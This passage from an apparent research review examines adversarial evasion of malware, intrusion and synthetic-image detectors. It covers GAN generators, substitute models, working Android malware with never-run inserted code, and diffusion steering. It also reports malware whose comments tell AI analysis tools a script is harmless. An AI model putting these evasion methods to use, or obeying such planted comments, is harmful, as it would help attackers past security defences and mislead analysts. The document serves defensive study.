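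A later repetition was much less successful. *Mal-D2GAN* (Hoang, Pham and Bui, 2025) reports running MalGAN on 20,000 samples, after which a random forest still caught 31.8% of the altered malware. A detector that compares each program with its nearest neighbours in the training data caught 61.3%. Shorter training may explain part of the gap. Hu and Tan's generator took about 40 passes through its data to converge, while Hoang and colleagues stopped after 20 passes through a much smaller collection. By a rough count, their generator had altered only a sixth as many malware vectors.

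Hoang and colleagues then added a second detector to the training, which learns to separate the generator's output from harmless programs. This is an ordinary GAN discriminator, which MalGAN had replaced with the substitute detector. With the same number of passes, detection rates for all eight targets fell to between 0 and 2.4%. They had also changed the loss, so the discriminator may not explain the whole drop, but the result agrees with AdvGAN's ablation. Training a generator partly to resemble harmless data seems to help it even when the attacker only cares about evasion.

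### Why the substitute has to keep learning

An attack often fails if the attacker trains the substitute only once, on ordinary programs, and then stops querying the target. The four-feature example shows why. An attacker might still prefer this approach because it would need fewer queries and attract less attention.

Suppose the target is a decision tree that flags any program with both the first and the fourth feature. Suppose also that all the malware in the attacker's collection looks like (1, 0, 0, 1), and that every harmless program has the third feature but lacks the first or the fourth. A substitute with the weights above agrees with the target on all of these programs. But on (1, 1, 1, 1), the substitute gives 0.18, while the target flags the program. The collection contained nothing like that vector, so nothing had forced the two to agree on it.

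A generator makes this worse because it is trained to produce the inputs that the substitute scores lowest, and many of these are far from the training data. When the attacker submits (1, 1, 1, 1) and adds the target's label to the training data, the second and third features are no longer enough for the substitute to classify a program as benign. The generator then has to produce different inputs. Each round of queries corrects the substitute on the kinds of inputs that the generator has just started to produce.

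Xiao and colleagues measured how much retraining the substitute model helps in the query-access version of AdvGAN. They trained one substitute on the target's outputs for ordinary images and kept it fixed. They retrained another in every round on the target's outputs for both ordinary images and the generator's latest images. Against two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the generator succeeded 10.3% and 13.3% of the time with the fixed substitute, and 78.5% and 81.8% with the retrained one.

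On MNIST, their attack with a fixed substitute had success rates of 30.7%, 66.6% and 87.3% against three targets, the last of which had the same architecture as the substitute. Retraining the substitute raised all three rates to between 90% and 94%, so it largely made up for a wrong guess about the target's design. Biggio and colleagues had assumed an attacker who did not need to guess the design.

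Retraining the substitute does not guarantee that an attack will work on new programs. Hu and Tan also attacked their random forest with a gradient search, which altered each program separately, using a substitute to choose the most helpful feature to add at each step. With a fixed substitute, the forest still detected 90.96% of the malware in the test set. They then retrained the substitute on the altered programs from the training set, as labelled by the forest. Detection fell to 46.18% on those programs, but only to 90.12% on the test set. MalGAN had no such gap between training and test programs. One likely reason is that a single network alters all of them, so it can move a new program into a region where the target has already labelled many similar vectors.

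Training the generator requires many queries to the detector. In the experiment with shared data, MalGAN trained on roughly 32,000 malicious programs and altered each one again in every pass. After 40 passes, that comes to about 1.3 million queries, not counting those for harmless programs. A company that limits queries or watches for unusual numbers of them would have plenty of time to notice the attack.

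### The same design for network records

*IDSGAN* (Lin, Shi and Xue, 2018) applies the design to intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic. Each input is a record of one connection, with 41 features such as the protocol used and the share of recent connections that failed. A generator alters malicious records, the target detector labels them along with normal ones, and a network trained on those labels guides the generator. Lin and colleagues call this network the discriminator, and it has the same role as MalGAN's substitute.

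They replaced MalGAN's losses with those of the Wasserstein GAN, a variant built for more stable training. Its discriminator gives a score without upper or lower limits, and the generator simply minimises the average score of its output:

L_G = E[D(G(M, N))]

M is the malicious record and N is random noise. The loss has no logarithm, and the discriminator does not convert its score into a probability, so the training signal need not fade when the discriminator is confident.

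IDSGAN replaces the add-only rule by freezing the features that define each type of attack. For denial of service, which overwhelms a server with traffic, the frozen features describe the connection and the traffic in the preceding two seconds. With only those frozen, seven detectors that had caught 73% to 85% of denial-of-service records caught less than 2%. Lin and colleagues then froze a dozen more features. A nearest-neighbour detector now caught 71% of the altered records, almost as many as the 77% before the attack. The naive Bayes detector, a simple probabilistic model, still caught under 1%.

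The generator's success thus depended heavily on which features the experimenters let it change. Lin and colleagues worked with the standard NSL-KDD records and did not produce any actual traffic. For two rarer kinds of intrusion, the detectors caught at most 13% even before the records were altered, so their failure to catch the altered versions means little.

### Trained generator or separate search?

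An attacker who has gradients from the target detector or a substitute model can also search for the best change to each input separately, without a generator. Training a generator takes computation up front, but the trained generator can then alter each new input without a new search. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many inputs there are, how much the attacker may change them, and how many queries the target allows.

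A trained generator can alter images much faster than projected gradient descent, a standard search that takes many small gradient steps. *PAR-AdvGAN* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a successor to AdvGAN that applies its generator several times in a row, each time using both the original image and the version altered so far. Against one common classifier, it produced 335.5 images per second, compared with 5.5 for projected gradient descent. A method that takes a single gradient step per image reached 176.5, so the generator's large advantage is only over the slower and usually stronger searches. These figures exclude training time. Compared with projected gradient descent, the generator must produce about 20,000 images to save an hour, so it needs that many to make up for each hour of training.

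AdvGAN needs a new generator for every class the attacker wants to reach, as Bai and colleagues point out, so attacking a classifier with many classes can require much more training. Their generator instead takes the desired class as an input, and it averaged 87.8% success across a dataset with 100 classes. Attackers don't face this problem with a detector, because the only verdict useful to them is "harmless".

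A separate search for each input is a stronger attack than a trained generator when the attacker has full access. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) compared the two attacks on classifiers that assign one of two labels to time series of 144 to 235 measurements. Over three datasets and three types of target, a search with ten gradient steps changed more verdicts than the generators in six of nine cases. On one dataset, it changed 98.9% of a target's verdicts, compared with 87.3% for the best generator. The comparison gave the generators an advantage, because *GENADA* reports the best of several architectures for each case. In one of the three cases that the generators won, the ten-step search did worse than a single step, which suggests that the search was not working properly.

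Baronov and colleagues also analyse how far a generator falls short of a fresh search for the best change to each input. Part of the shortfall arises because the network cannot represent the best change for every input, and the rest because training stops before the generator is as good as it could be. They bound the first part by Lη²/2, where η is the largest distance between the generator's change and the best one, and L limits how quickly the gradient can vary. This bound holds only if the gradient is zero at the best change. Usually the best change lies at the edge of what the attacker allows, where a larger change would do more damage. The bound then needs another term, gη, where g is the size of the gradient at that point. With a linear score, L is zero and only gη remains. The shortfall therefore shrinks more slowly than the published formula implies as the generator improves.

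The evidence is mixed on whether trained generators beat gradient attacks when adversarial examples must transfer to a classifier the attacker cannot query. Zhang and colleagues made examples on Inception-v3 and tried them on seven other networks, some of them hardened. With the smallest changes they tested, AdvGAN averaged 31.0% and the best of seven gradient attacks averaged 38.3%. With the largest changes, AdvGAN averaged 63.8% and the best gradient attack 42.9%. When they made the examples on a different network, AdvGAN did worse than the best gradient attack at every size of change. Their own generator beat all the gradient attacks in both settings.

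*Everywhere Attack* (2025) reports the opposite ranking for the harder task of making the other classifier choose a particular wrong class. The strongest search, which takes 200 steps per image and tries to plant signs of the desired class in many places, succeeded 75.5% of the time. A generator trained for a single class succeeded 59.8% of the time, and one that covered ten classes 47.3%. However, the single-class generator beat the other five searches tested. The choice of a particular search or generator seems to matter at least as much as the choice between the two approaches. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review with its own benchmark, likewise finds that success varies with the generator's training objective and the target's architecture.

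The size of the permitted change helps explain the conflict. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) compared both approaches with pixel changes of up to 16 and up to 8 out of 255. The generators lost much more of their success at the lower limit, because they rely on drawing patterns that resemble the desired class, which requires larger changes. This is a disadvantage when the altered image has to look untouched, but it matters less for malware, where nobody looks at the feature vector and MalGAN could add any number of features.

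A learned attack can also work on inputs unlike its training data. *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) trained an attack on fakes from some image generators and tested it on fakes from another. Detection still fell substantially in most cases, which suggests that the attack had learned weaknesses of the detector rather than quirks of particular generators.

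The strongest argument for training an attack network is now that it can reduce the number of queries to the target detector. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained a network to disguise Android malware by choosing pieces of code to add from harmless apps and deciding when to submit the result. The network learns by reinforcement, so it is not a GAN, but like a generator it applies what it learned to every new file. It trains entirely on a substitute detector built from separate data. The target returns only verdicts, at most 20 per file.

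When the substitute had the same design and features as the target, the trained network evaded detection for 96.6% of files, with an average of 3.6 queries. The best search method, which ranks possible additions by their effect on the substitute's score, achieved 77.7% with 6.5 queries. Across all 1,764 pairings of substitute and target, most of them mismatched, the network's rate fell to 78.8% with 7.4 queries, and the search method's to 65.2% with 9.3. Random additions evaded detection for 59.4% of files. Much of the success therefore came from the freedom to add harmless code, so the lack of a random baseline in Hu and Tan's work is more of a concern.

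With a matching substitute, the search tied with the learned attack on two linear detectors and one neural network, where the substitute's score was a good guide to the target. It did worst against a detector trained by reinforcement learning, which it evaded 25.2% of the time, compared with 90.2% for the learned attack. McFadden and colleagues conclude that a search follows the details of the substitute's score, which are often wrong for the target, while their network learns what tends to work. They also found that applying the trained network afresh to a target succeeded 82% more often than submitting files that had already fooled the substitute.

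MalGAN, by contrast, used 1.3 million queries. A search that needs ten queries per file would use fewer in total until the attacker had some 130,000 files to disguise. Newer attacks on image classifiers are also designed to do most of the learning before they query the target. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes two of them. CGAttack carries over part of a generator trained on substitute models and uses queries to adjust the rest. MCGAttack trains its generator across many substitutes so that a few replies from a new target should be enough to adapt it.

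## Evading malware and intrusion detectors with working programs and traffic

An attacker can submit an altered image directly, because the detector takes pixels as input. MalGAN and IDSGAN, however, produce only lists of numbers. To use one, the attacker needs a working program, or real network traffic, from which the detector would compute the same numbers. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021) stress this difference in their survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*. Finding adversarial features is fairly easy, but an adversarial file must also keep a valid format, run, and do the same harm as before.

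### From a vector back to a program

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) describes the difficulty formally. A function φ turns an object z in problem space, such as an app, into a feature vector x = φ(z). For most software detectors, φ has no inverse, because many programs share the same vector and some vectors match no program. φ also has no useful gradient, because programs do not change smoothly. The attacker can compute an ideal change δ to the vector, but must then search for an edit to the program that produces approximately that change.

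Editing a real program rarely changes only the intended features. A function call needs valid arguments, and the code that prepares them may call other functions or load other libraries. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features and write them as η, so the edited program has the feature vector x + δ + η.

In the four-feature example from the previous section, adding the second and third features lowered the program's sum from 3 to −1.5 and its score to 0.18. Suppose the detector has a fifth feature, with a weight of 2, for a function that the third feature depends on. The edited program then has a sum of 0.5 and a score of 0.62, and the detector still flags it. Side effects can also help the attacker, but they are hard to predict because the same code can have different side effects in different programs.

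Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real program can evade a detector only if a permitted change to its feature vector would also evade it, provided the rules for changing vectors are no stricter than the limits on changing real programs. The converse holds if the attacker can make every permitted change to the vector without side effects, as with pixels in an image. This is rarely true of software, so a successful attack on feature vectors does not show that working malware could evade the detector. Pierazzi and colleagues counted roughly 40 papers on malware among more than 1,600 on adversarial machine learning from the preceding six years, and many of those 40 dealt only with vectors.

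### Four constraints on real attacks

One proposal is to judge attacks by four constraints. The first is the set of available transformations, which are the edits the attacker can make automatically. For example, an attacker may be able to add code to an app but not safely remove any.

The second constraint is that the edited malware must still behave as it did before. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers run tests or choose edits that cannot affect behaviour.

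Third, the result must look plausible to a person who inspects it. Finally, the attack must be robust to preprocessing, meaning that its changes survive any cleaning or filtering before the detector computes its features. One earlier attack appended carefully chosen bytes to the end of Windows programs, where they did not affect how the programs ran, but a defender could strip them off before scanning.

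MalGAN partly satisfies the first constraint because it only adds imported functions. However, Hu and Tan never built the altered programs, so they support their claim to preserve semantics only by argument. The easiest way to add such a feature is to import a function without calling it, which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, but a defender can discard unused imports. An import that the program calls would survive that check, but the call might have side effects that MalGAN does not account for. With no limit on additions, a small program could also end up with an implausible set of imports.

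IDSGAN has more trouble with the first constraint. An attacker controls the packets they send, but monitoring software computes the record from those packets, the replies, and often other connections. In *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN*, Zolbayar, Weisman and colleagues (2022) also object to IDSGAN's fixed list of frozen features. The features an attack depends on can differ between networks, and unlimited changes to the others easily produce impossible records. For instance, in the NSL-KDD data that Lin and colleagues used, some features summarise the last two seconds of traffic and others a longer period. Recent connections count towards both, so an attacker cannot set the two groups independently. Plausibility matters less here because people seldom inspect individual records, but a simple consistency check could reject contradictory records before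 they reach the detector.

### How many altered records are impossible?

Grini, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks*, measured how often attacks break such rules. They trained a neural network on NSL-KDD and ran seven standard attacks, including the single-step gradient attack of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy and projected gradient descent, on the dataset's malicious records. They did not test a GAN or any other trained generator.

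Grini and colleagues then discarded every record that broke certain rules. For example, a connection can use only one protocol, and the protocol limits which services and status flags the record can contain. Up to 80.3% of the altered records were invalid, depending on the attack. Attacks that slightly change every feature were poorly suited to the task, while an attack that keeps the total change as small as possible produced the fewest invalid records. Removing the invalid records reduced the researchers' measure of severity by between 52% and almost 100% for most attacks.

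When Grini and colleagues made the examples on a convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, four of the attacks produced no valid records. They take this as a sign that complex models are more robust. But the attacks ignored the rules while searching, and an attack that followed them might have succeeded on the same model. For the same reason, the 80.3% mainly shows that methods designed for images transfer poorly to network records. However, the published filter checks protocols, services, flags and yes/no fields, but not whether the counts and averages in a record agree, so some of the "valid" records may be impossible too.

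### Building the rules into the generator

Zolbayar and colleagues designed NIDSGAN to obey such rules during training. Its generator adds a perturbation to a real attack record and minimises a loss with the same three parts as AdvGAN's. The discriminator trains the generator to produce records that resemble real attacks rather than harmless traffic, which should help preserve the attack.

Two further steps enforce the rules:

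1. A mask sets the change to zero for every feature that the protocol or the type of attack fixes, and for categories such as the service.
2. After adding the change, the system clips each feature to the range between the lowest and highest values in real attacks of the same type.

Zolbayar and colleagues compared three generators on NSL-KDD, with and without the rules. The attacker trained a substitute on either about 60,000 or only 740 records labelled by the target.

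| Generator | Success without rules | With rules, 60,000 records | With rules, 740 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| IDSGAN | 100% | 19% | 19% |
| NIDSGAN | 100% | 96% | 75% |

The comparison favours NIDSGAN, the only one of the three designed for these rules. The comparison is still the best evidence that domain rules alone do not protect a detector, because a generator can learn to work within them. The rules did make the attack harder. With full access, NIDSGAN needed changes about twice as large to reach 80% success under the rules as without them.

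The result with 740 records depends partly on extra queries used to retrain the substitute on the target's verdicts, which raised success by up to 22 percentage points. The more detailed results for 740 records show success rates of 64% to 70% against three neural-network detectors, so the 75% in the comparison may be slightly too high. The attack still needed only a tiny fraction of MalGAN's 1.3 million queries.

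On a second dataset, CICIDS-2017, 140 labelled records were enough for at least 90% success against all three detectors. Zolbayar and colleagues attribute this mainly to the dataset's size, which leaves a wider range of permitted changes, and to its high share of harmless traffic. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven features in this dataset, all describing packet sizes, could each separate attacks from harmless traffic with over 97% accuracy on their own. This suggests another reason, since a detector trained on such data may rely heavily on a few of these features, and small changes to those few could then be enough to evade it.

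An attacker may not be able to make those changes in practice. Four of the seven features describe packets sent back to whoever opened the connection, and the machine under attack normally determines their size. Clipping each feature to its own range does not solve this problem and still permits contradictions, such as a maximum packet size below the average. Zolbayar and colleagues worked only with feature vectors and left sending real traffic to future work. Nassiri and colleagues applied no such rules in their attack and caution that their results do not show that anyone could generate the corresponding traffic. Packet-level methods such as PLAA, which they cite, edit the packets and then compute the features from them, so the values in a record are necessarily consistent.

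### Android malware that still runs

Pierazzi and colleagues went further and built working apps. They attacked DREBIN, a linear detector that checks which permissions, web addresses and other components an app contains. They assumed full access to the detector and used a step-by-step search rather than a GAN.

The researchers first collected pieces of code from harmless apps, choosing those with features that DREBIN associated most strongly with harmlessness. They inserted each piece into a nearly empty app to measure its side effects, and discarded pieces that looked malicious overall. For each malicious app, the search added up the effects of the most useful pieces until the predicted score fell below the threshold. It then inserted the code and checked the finished app against the detector. The inserted code was placed behind a condition that is always false when the app runs but is difficult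 to resolve by reading the code. The additions therefore never ran, the malware behaved as before, and a tool that removes unreachable code would have difficulty recognising them.

The dataset contained about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. DREBIN caught 5,330 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, and the attack started from those 5,330. Every altered app that the software could build evaded the detector. The build failed for 10.5% of apps when the attack aimed for a score just below the detection threshold, and for 15% when it aimed for a score typical of harmless apps. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute these failures to bugs in the code-editing tool and exclude them from their success rate. If they are counted, the attack worked on at least 85% of the apps. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds per app.

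Sec-SVM, a hardened version of DREBIN, spreads its weights more evenly over the features so that an attacker has to change more of them. This works when the attacker has to change each feature separately, but a single piece of real code can add many features at once. Every completed app again evaded detection, although 20% to 27% of builds failed. The hardening also lowered the detection rate before any attack. Sec-SVM caught only 4,108 of the malicious apps, or 69%, compared with DREBIN's 90%.

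These experiments show that the gap between feature space and problem space does not by itself protect detectors. But because the inserted code never runs, a detector that observes the app's behaviour would still see the original malware. Pierazzi and colleagues checked only that the altered apps installed and started, though their method gives good reason to expect that every function still worked. Attackers do not seem to need full access to the detector, since McFadden and colleagues' network needed only a few verdicts per file.

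### Detectors whose score can only rise

MalGAN and the DREBIN attack both leave the suspicious features in place and add harmless-looking ones to outweigh them. A monotone detector prevents this because adding a feature cannot lower its score. A linear detector is monotone only if no feature has a negative weight.

The four-feature detector had weights of (2, −1.5, −3, 2) and a bias of −1. Replacing the two negative weights with zero gives (2, 0, 0, 2). The malicious program (1, 0, 0, 1) still has a sum of 3 and a score of 0.95, but adding the second feature, the third, or both no longer changes the score. More training would not help MalGAN here, since every vector it can produce contains all the original features and so scores at least 0.95. Unlike a detector retrained on altered malware, a monotone detector is guaranteed to resist every add-only attack.

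However, a monotone detector cannot use evidence that a program is harmless. Suppose a legitimate backup program has all four features. The original detector gives it a score of 0.18 and lets it pass, while the monotone version gives it 0.95. Better weights or a more complex model cannot solve this, because the backup program has every feature of the malware and two more. Any monotone detector that flags the malware must therefore flag the backup program too. The designer has to accept the false alarm, miss the malware, or find other features that distinguish the two.

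Pierazzi and colleagues report that monotone detectors of Windows malware in a 2018 study by Incer and colleagues had high false positives, and that their detection rate fell by 13% on average. Designers also had to spend time choosing features by hand, preferring those that are hard for an attacker to change.

The guarantee covers only additions to the feature vector. If an attacker can rewrite the malware so that a suspicious feature disappears, the score may fall. Pierazzi and colleagues also raise the possibility that an attacker could start from a harmless app and add as little malicious code as possible, which might keep the score low enough to evade detection. Network traffic poses a further difficulty because adding packets can lower some features, as when extra short packets reduce the average packet length. A monotone intrusion detector would therefore need features such as totals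 and maxima, which extra packets cannot reduce.

### What malware authors have been doing

Reports from security companies up to November 2026 show attackers using AI mainly to write code and find weaknesses. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco, lists software development and vulnerability research among attackers' main uses of AI, and found that skilled attackers gained far more from it than novices. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in November, describes a system of AI models that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities without a person directing each step, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026). Google's chief threat analyst said that attackers were mostly exploiting known types of weakness faster and at larger scale.

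Some attackers use AI to avoid detection. In June 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program that prompts a language model for new ways to disguise its own code. It appeared unfinished and could not yet compromise a victim's computer. Google has since reported malware containing AI-generated decoy code. Adding decoy code resembles the add-only attacks in the research literature, but a language model can write decoys without feedback from a detector.

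Malware authors have also begun to target the language models that analysts use to examine suspicious files. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) traced this technique through 84 samples from four malware families. One script carried a comment telling AI tools that it was harmless and only generated prime numbers. The same comment later appeared word for word in nine other scripts, from at least four authors. The most effective of these techniques swayed the analysis in about 35% of test runs. Such text is a kind of adversarial example, but attackers could write it by hand and copy it from one another. It also has to be in plain text, which makes it easy to find.

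*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives the most systematic count. Unit 42 collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, though in some cases the connection was only a name. Only 12 had reached the company's customers' computers, and its products detected all of them. Unit 42 judged that AI had changed how malware authors wrote code but had not helped them evade detection. It does not describe any generator trained against a detector.

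Unit 42 has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its data on customers' computers end in June 2025. It could count only malware that had already been identified, so a program that evaded every detector would be missing. Even a captured file might not reveal how its author chose the additions, since the generator stays on the attacker's machine. The reports are therefore weak evidence that nobody uses trained generators, but they show that attackers have simpler options. Seven of the 12 samples that reached customers were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that tries to switch off Windows' built-in antivirus instead of fooling it.

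## Evading detectors of synthetic images

A synthetic image is easier to disguise than malware because it only has to look plausible, whereas malware must keep working after it is changed. However, today's generators still leave traces that a detector can find.

### What image detectors look for

Many generators start with a small grid of numbers and enlarge it in several steps until it becomes an image. This enlargement, called upsampling, can leave a regular pattern. For example, a layer might double the width of a row by spreading each value over three output pixels, starting two pixels further along for each new value. Every second output pixel then receives contributions from two values, while the pixels in between receive only one. Training can even this out, but a faint checkerboard often remains. People rarely notice it, but it stands out when the image is broken down into frequencies.

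A camera's lens, sensor and built-in software leave traces in every photograph, and an image that never passed through a camera lacks them. An image assembled from two photographs has different traces in different places. *Attacking Image Splicing Detection and Localization Algorithms Using Synthetic Traces* (Fang and Stamm, 2022) describes detectors that compare pairs of patches from one image and estimate whether both have the same source.

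Reconstruction-based detectors use part of an image generator to test an image. Latent diffusion models work on a compressed version of an image. An encoder E compresses it and a decoder D turns the compressed version back into pixels. Every image from such a model has come out of D, so encoding and decoding it again changes it very little, while a photograph usually changes more. A detector called AEROBLADE uses this difference directly as its score:

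Δ(x) = d(x, D(E(x)))

Here d is LPIPS, a measure of visible difference that a neural network computes. A low score suggests that the image is synthetic. AEROBLADE needs the generator's encoder and decoder but no training. DIRE, a related detector, runs the whole diffusion process backwards and forwards and trains a classifier on the difference between the original image and the result.

Most detectors learn whatever separates the real and synthetic images in their training data rather than targeting a specific trace, so their success depends on which generators produced the synthetic images.

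### From one GAN to the generators of 2026

Early detectors often failed on images from generators they had not trained on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) showed in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* that this was avoidable. They trained a standard network on 720,000 images, half real and half from a single GAN design, ProGAN, and tested it on ten other generators. Average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks synthetic images above real ones, was at least 88% for eight of the ten, compared with 50% for guessing.

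Randomly blurring and compressing the training images raised average precision from 67.0% to 98.1% on one GAN but lowered it from 98.2% to 66.3% on face swaps, probably because it taught the detector to ignore the fine detail that revealed the swaps. All the generators in the test used upsampling in much the same way, so the result provided little evidence about other designs. According to the review of earlier work in *GenSyn10* (2026), detectors trained on GAN images fail on diffusion images, and vice versa.

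Images from recent generators are even harder to detect. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) tested twelve detectors, some as released and others retrained, on images from generators not used in the retraining. The table shows the accuracy of two released detectors and the best result among all twelve.

| Images from | RINE | B-Free | Best of twelve |
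|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 81.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 53.4% | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| Z-Image | 41.1% | 75.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 50.4% | 72.1% | 76.4% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 45.0% | 60.2% | 77.5% |

Detectors trained on newer images can also fail. *AIGI-26* (2026) trained six detectors on its own collection of images from modern generators and tested them on a different collection. None exceeded 60% accuracy on FLUX.2 or 63% on Nano Banana 2. A better threshold would have prevented some errors on GPT-Image 2, where one detector had an accuracy of 68.8% but an average precision of 86.4%. On Nano Banana 2, however, the same detector's average precision was only 41.1%. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that detectors did worse on images from GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2,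 though its test set includes local edits as well as fully synthetic images.

An attacker with access to the newest generators may therefore be able to evade detectors without altering the images. For the same reason, a high evasion rate is informative only alongside the rate for unaltered images.

### Adding the traces of a real photograph

Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Making Generated Images Hard To Spot*, trained a generator to disguise images made by other GANs. The generator takes a synthetic image I and outputs an altered version G(I) with the same size and content. As in AdvGAN, it computes a change and adds it to the input. It can process images of any size.

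The training resembles that of a GAN, but one or more detectors with fixed weights replace the discriminator. The generator minimises

L = α · L_p + L_c

L_p = (1/N) · ‖I − G(I)‖₁

L_c = −log C(G(I))

L_p is the average change per pixel over the image's N pixels, and it keeps the altered image close to the original. L_c is small when the detector assigns a high probability, C(G(I)), to the altered image being real. Zhao and Stamm tried a range of values for α and chose 20 for faces and 100 for objects.

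With full access, the attacker trains the generator against the target detector itself. Without any access, not even queries, the attacker trains it against several substitute detectors at once:

L_c = Σ βₛ · (−log Cₛ(G(I)))

Each detector s has its own weight βₛ. Detectors place the boundary between real and synthetic images differently, and an image that all of them classify as real should lie well inside the region that most detectors accept. Zhao and Stamm trained eight detectors. For each target, they used the others as substitutes, except Xception, which they left out to save memory, so the generator usually trained against six. The table gives the average success rates over all eight detectors and the results for five of them.

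| Target detector | Faces: trained on target | Faces: target unseen | Objects: trained on target | Objects: target unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 100% | 91.1% | 99.5% | 96.6% |
| CamID CNN | 94.3% | 91.2% | 93.1% | 99.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.2% | 24.4% | 95.2% | 80.5% |
| MISLNet | 99.4% | 39.8% | 92.7% | 25.0% |
| SRNet | 88.1% | 88.8% | 82.9% | 8.5% |
| Average of eight | 93.7% | 75.1% | 91.6% | 70.3% |

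The object generator had trained only on ProGAN images but also disguised images from five other GANs. Success rates against unseen detectors varied widely around their averages, from 8.5% to 99.1%, and an attacker who cannot query the target cannot tell where in that range an attack will fall. Success against unseen detectors also required larger changes to the images. The published image-quality figures imply that a typical pixel changed by about 2 levels out of 255, compared with less than 1 when the generator had trained on the target detector.

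The results only partly support Zhao and Stamm's description of the generator as synthesising the traces of real photographs. The generator was never given a real photograph and learned about them only through the detectors. If it had fully reproduced their traces, MISLNet should have classified its output as real as often as the other detectors did. It more likely learned to reproduce some genuine photographic traces and to exploit errors that most of the detectors shared.

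The generator transferred much better than standard gradient attacks with similar image quality. On faces, it fooled unseen detectors 75.1% of the time, compared with 10% for the best gradient attack. However, each gradient attack used only one substitute detector at a time, and the published figures are averages over the substitutes. Some of the generator's advantage may therefore come from training against several detectors rather than from the generator itself.

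Two related attacks target detectors of edited photographs. Zhao, Chen and Stamm (2021), in *A Transferable Anti-Forensic Attack on Forensic CNNs Using A Generative Adversarial Network*, kept a true discriminator alongside the set of substitutes, so the generator also learned from unaltered photographs. To attack detectors that compare patches, Fang and Stamm first trained a generator to imitate one camera model, then to make any two patches of its output appear to share a source. Altering each patch separately would work poorly because the traces have to match across the whole image and the attacker may not know where the detector divides it. The attack fooled two detectors used in its training and transferred to a third, Noiseprint. Fang and Stamm also used it to make real content look fake, which could help discredit an authentic photograph.

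### What makes an attack transfer

Attacks have had uneven results against unseen detectors. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) examines what a substitute needs to have in common with its target. The researchers trained 60 detectors of manipulated faces, combining six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on general photographs or for face recognition) and five sets of manipulated training images. They then altered 2,000 fakes to fool each detector and tested them on the other 59, giving 3,540 source-target pairs.

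They searched for a separate change to each image instead of training a generator, and changed each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. One attack, AutoAttack, combines several standard searches. The other, CW-EOT, searches for a change that still works after small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and added noise. With full access to the detector, both succeeded more than 99% of the time. The next table shows how many percentage points a shared property added to the success rate on other detectors, with the other measured properties held fixed.

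| Source and target share | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Manipulated training images | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Only the broad type of network | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The effect of pretraining matters in practice because many detector designers start from the same public models, which attackers can also download. *RAID* (2025), which presents a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors, also notes that attacks transfer better between detectors with similar designs.

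Averaged over all source detectors, AutoAttack fooled other detectors only 7.2% of the time and CW-EOT 19.5%. These averages can understate the risk to a detector. If attacks made on each of ten sources fool the target on a different tenth of the images, the average success rate is 10%, yet every image has one version that passes. Attacks made on a single source can also fail simply because that source has little in common with the target.

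Mamede and colleagues counted how often at least one substitute detector produced a version of a fake that evaded the target, excluding substitutes that shared the target's network design or its complete set of manipulated training images. Even so, 64.5% of the fakes that the average target had caught had a version that evaded it. This is an upper limit on what an attacker could expect, because it takes the best of 60 to 80 versions of each image, and an attacker would need feedback or many attempts to find that version. The detectors were also fairly weak, with an average AUROC of 75.3% on a mixture of manipulations before any attack, and each configuration was trained only once. Still, a low success rate from one substitute is poor evidence that a detector is robust.

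Attacks on detectors of synthetic speech also transfer unevenly. *Can DeepFake Speech be Reliably Detected?* (2024) found that on recordings similar to the training data, attacks without full access transferred better than full-access attacks, partly because they changed the audio more. In *FoeGlass* (2026), recordings chosen to fool one detector usually fooled others more often than ordinary synthetic speech did, but detectors trained on speech from the same generator were harder to fool. For synthetic singing, *Escaping the Linearity Trap* (2026) reports that the best pair of substitutes had different pretraining objectives and that adding a third helped little. *SHIELD* (2025) cites earlier work in which GAN-based attacks cut the accuracy of speech detectors to nearly zero.

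### Steering a diffusion model

The attacks so far alter a finished image. Du, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *TIGA*, instead steer a diffusion model while it is producing one. They leave the model's weights unchanged and assume that the target detector returns its confidence score. The attacker also has full access to three substitute detectors. The diffusion model removes noise in 50 steps, and at each step the attack works roughly as follows:

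1. The model predicts the finished image from the current, noisy version.
2. The attacker uses the substitutes' gradients to find a direction that should make the image look more real to a detector. To save computation, this direction is updated only every five steps.
3. The attacker picks ten directions around it, moves the predicted image slightly forwards and backwards along each, and submits both versions to the target. The difference between the two scores shows how useful that direction is.
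4. The attacker combines the useful directions, reduces the fine detail in the result and adds it to the noisy version. The model then continues from there.

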